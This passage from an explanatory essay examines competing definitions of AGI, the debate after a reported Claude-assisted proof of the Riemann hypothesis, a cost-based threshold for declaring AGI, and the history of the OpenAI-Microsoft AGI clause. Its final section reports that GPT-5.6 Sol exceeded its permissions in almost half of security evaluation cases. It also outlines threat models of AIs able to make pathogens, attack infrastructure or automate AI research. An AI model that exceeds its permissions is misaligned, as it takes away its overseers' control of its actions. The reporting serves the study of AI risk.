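In November the public debate turned to superintelligence, or AI far beyond the human level. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. By the 27th, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, and all the main ones succeeded, according to Inc. Russia. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it.

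Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant. Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) answered that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training.

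That reader had noticed the role of prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. A teenager starts driving lessons with years of experience of moving objects and other people's intentions, so 20 hours understates what it takes to learn to drive. Even so, the example shows a real gap in what machines can do, and a proof in number theory doesn't close it, because the proof is evidence of extraordinary depth in only one field. If Claude did most of the work, the proof belongs in the third tier of evidence that Chen and colleagues describe, but Alpöge worked with the model, and a joint result doesn't show what either could have done alone.

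Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% that month. He evidently didn't think it had already arrived.

### Blurred borders

People agreed more easily about AGI when it was further away. Toner describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas, which looks like a single point from a distance. The term was useful then for describing something beyond programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

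The essay *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* compares approaching AGI to travelling to New York. People who are far away can agree to go there without saying what they mean by "New York". As they get closer, they have to choose between the state and the city, then between Brooklyn and Broadway, and eventually pick a theatre and a row of seats. The essay concludes that so much disagreement about whether AGI exists is a sign that it is close.

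The comparison explains why the disagreement has grown, but it doesn't show that AGI is close under every definition. A system that already meets Agüera y Arcas's definition could be many years from doing most economically valuable work, just as someone who has crossed the state line may still be hundreds of miles from Broadway. Anyone estimating how far away AGI is therefore has to say which definition they are using.

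### Declaring AGI too early or too late

People who declare AGI too early may trust a system with work it can't do, while those who declare it too late may fail to prepare for a system that already has the abilities they were waiting for. Todd describes another risk of declaring AGI early. If people hear that AGI is here and see little change, they may conclude that it was never going to matter much, and pay less attention when a much more capable system arrives.

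Each definition can lead to both mistakes:

| Definition | How people could declare AGI too early | How they could declare it too late |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | They choose tasks that machines happen to do well | They demand success at every task, including physical ones |
| Learning efficiency | They treat one benchmark as the whole range of human skills | They keep adding tasks that most people couldn't learn either |
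| Ability map | Their list omits an ability that is hard to test | One weak ability keeps a very capable system below 100% |
| Mechanism | A component resembles part of the mind but does a different job | A capable system works in an unfamiliar way |

Task-performance definitions are the most likely to lead people to declare AGI too early, because the person making the claim can often choose the tasks. A mechanism definition is the most likely to delay recognition, because a machine could take over most office work without ever working like a human mind internally. An ability map also tends to delay recognition if it requires full marks on every ability. For the learning-efficiency definition, the more immediate risk is an early declaration, because people could easily mistake a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score for the general ability it samples.

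How much certainty to require depends on which mistake would cost more. Let E be the cost of treating a system as an AGI when it isn't one, L the cost of failing to do so when it is, and p the probability that it is. Treating it as an AGI has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. The first is lower when

p > E / (E + L)

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require better security at an AI company, and thinks acting too late would do nine times as much harm as acting too early. It should act once the probability that the company's system is AGI exceeds 10%. A hospital considering replacing its doctors with the same system might judge that moving too early would do nine times as much harm as moving too late, so it should wait until the probability exceeds 90%. If the evidence puts the probability at 50%, the regulator should act and the hospital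 should wait, although they agree about the system and the definition.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that a declaration of AGI, by any definition, gives businesses, policymakers and safety researchers nothing to act on. A company that wants to automate its accounts learns more from testing a system on them than from an announcement that the system is AGI. However, one very large contract did depend on such a declaration for several years.

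### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but a phrase such as "most economically valuable work" leaves much room for legal dispute.

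In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a criterion for AGI that was easier to measure. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is a poor substitute for intelligence, although it is easier to measure. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still earn little if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply, while a much narrower system could earn $100 billion from advertising. The test also required judgement, because it depended on whether the systems were *able* to generate the profits, so the companies could have disagreed long before OpenAI had earned the money. It did suit the investors, whose rights would last until OpenAI could repay them.

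The companies changed the procedure in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that the two companies would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service also lasted until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, so an outside panel made sense. But experts can't agree on a verdict unless they share a definition, and the replies to Chen and colleagues show how widely experts can disagree.

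An amendment of 27 April 2026 replaced the event with dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called AGI a "very poorly defined" term, Information Age reported. Four months after the amendment, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but his opinion no longer affected what either company owed the other.

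### Dangerous abilities before AGI

A safety rule that takes effect only when AGI arrives could come too late, even if everyone recognised AGI that day, because other dangerous systems could arrive first. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI separately from AGI, by what they could do. A "pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A "cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. A "recursive AI" could do all AI research and development without people and so create much more advanced systems.

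An AI can be dangerous without having every ability on an AGI checklist. One that attacks power grids has to know about software, reason well and keep track of a long plan, but it could be just as dangerous if it scored zero for hearing and couldn't judge whether two words rhyme. It also doesn't need to learn efficiently if its developers gave it enormous amounts of practice, and it could do the same damage whether or not it thought like a person.

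Dangerous AI could arrive before or after AGI, because a dangerous system may need fewer abilities than an AGI but more skill in each. A well-educated adult can't usually design a new virus, so a system that matched such an adult on all ten abilities would be an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition without being a pandemic AI. If AGI arrived with the first language models, as Agüera y Arcas believes, it came before most of the dangers people associate with it. Todd thinks that AI able to automate AI research could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs.

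AI systems can master tasks in an uneven order. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, but the model completed fewer than half of the business processes in AutomationBench. General ability is also a poor guide to how a system will behave. In OpenAI's security evaluations, the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in almost half of the cases, while the company said that Astra never did, according to Live Science. OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, and it did not have to settle whether the model was an AGI to make that decision.
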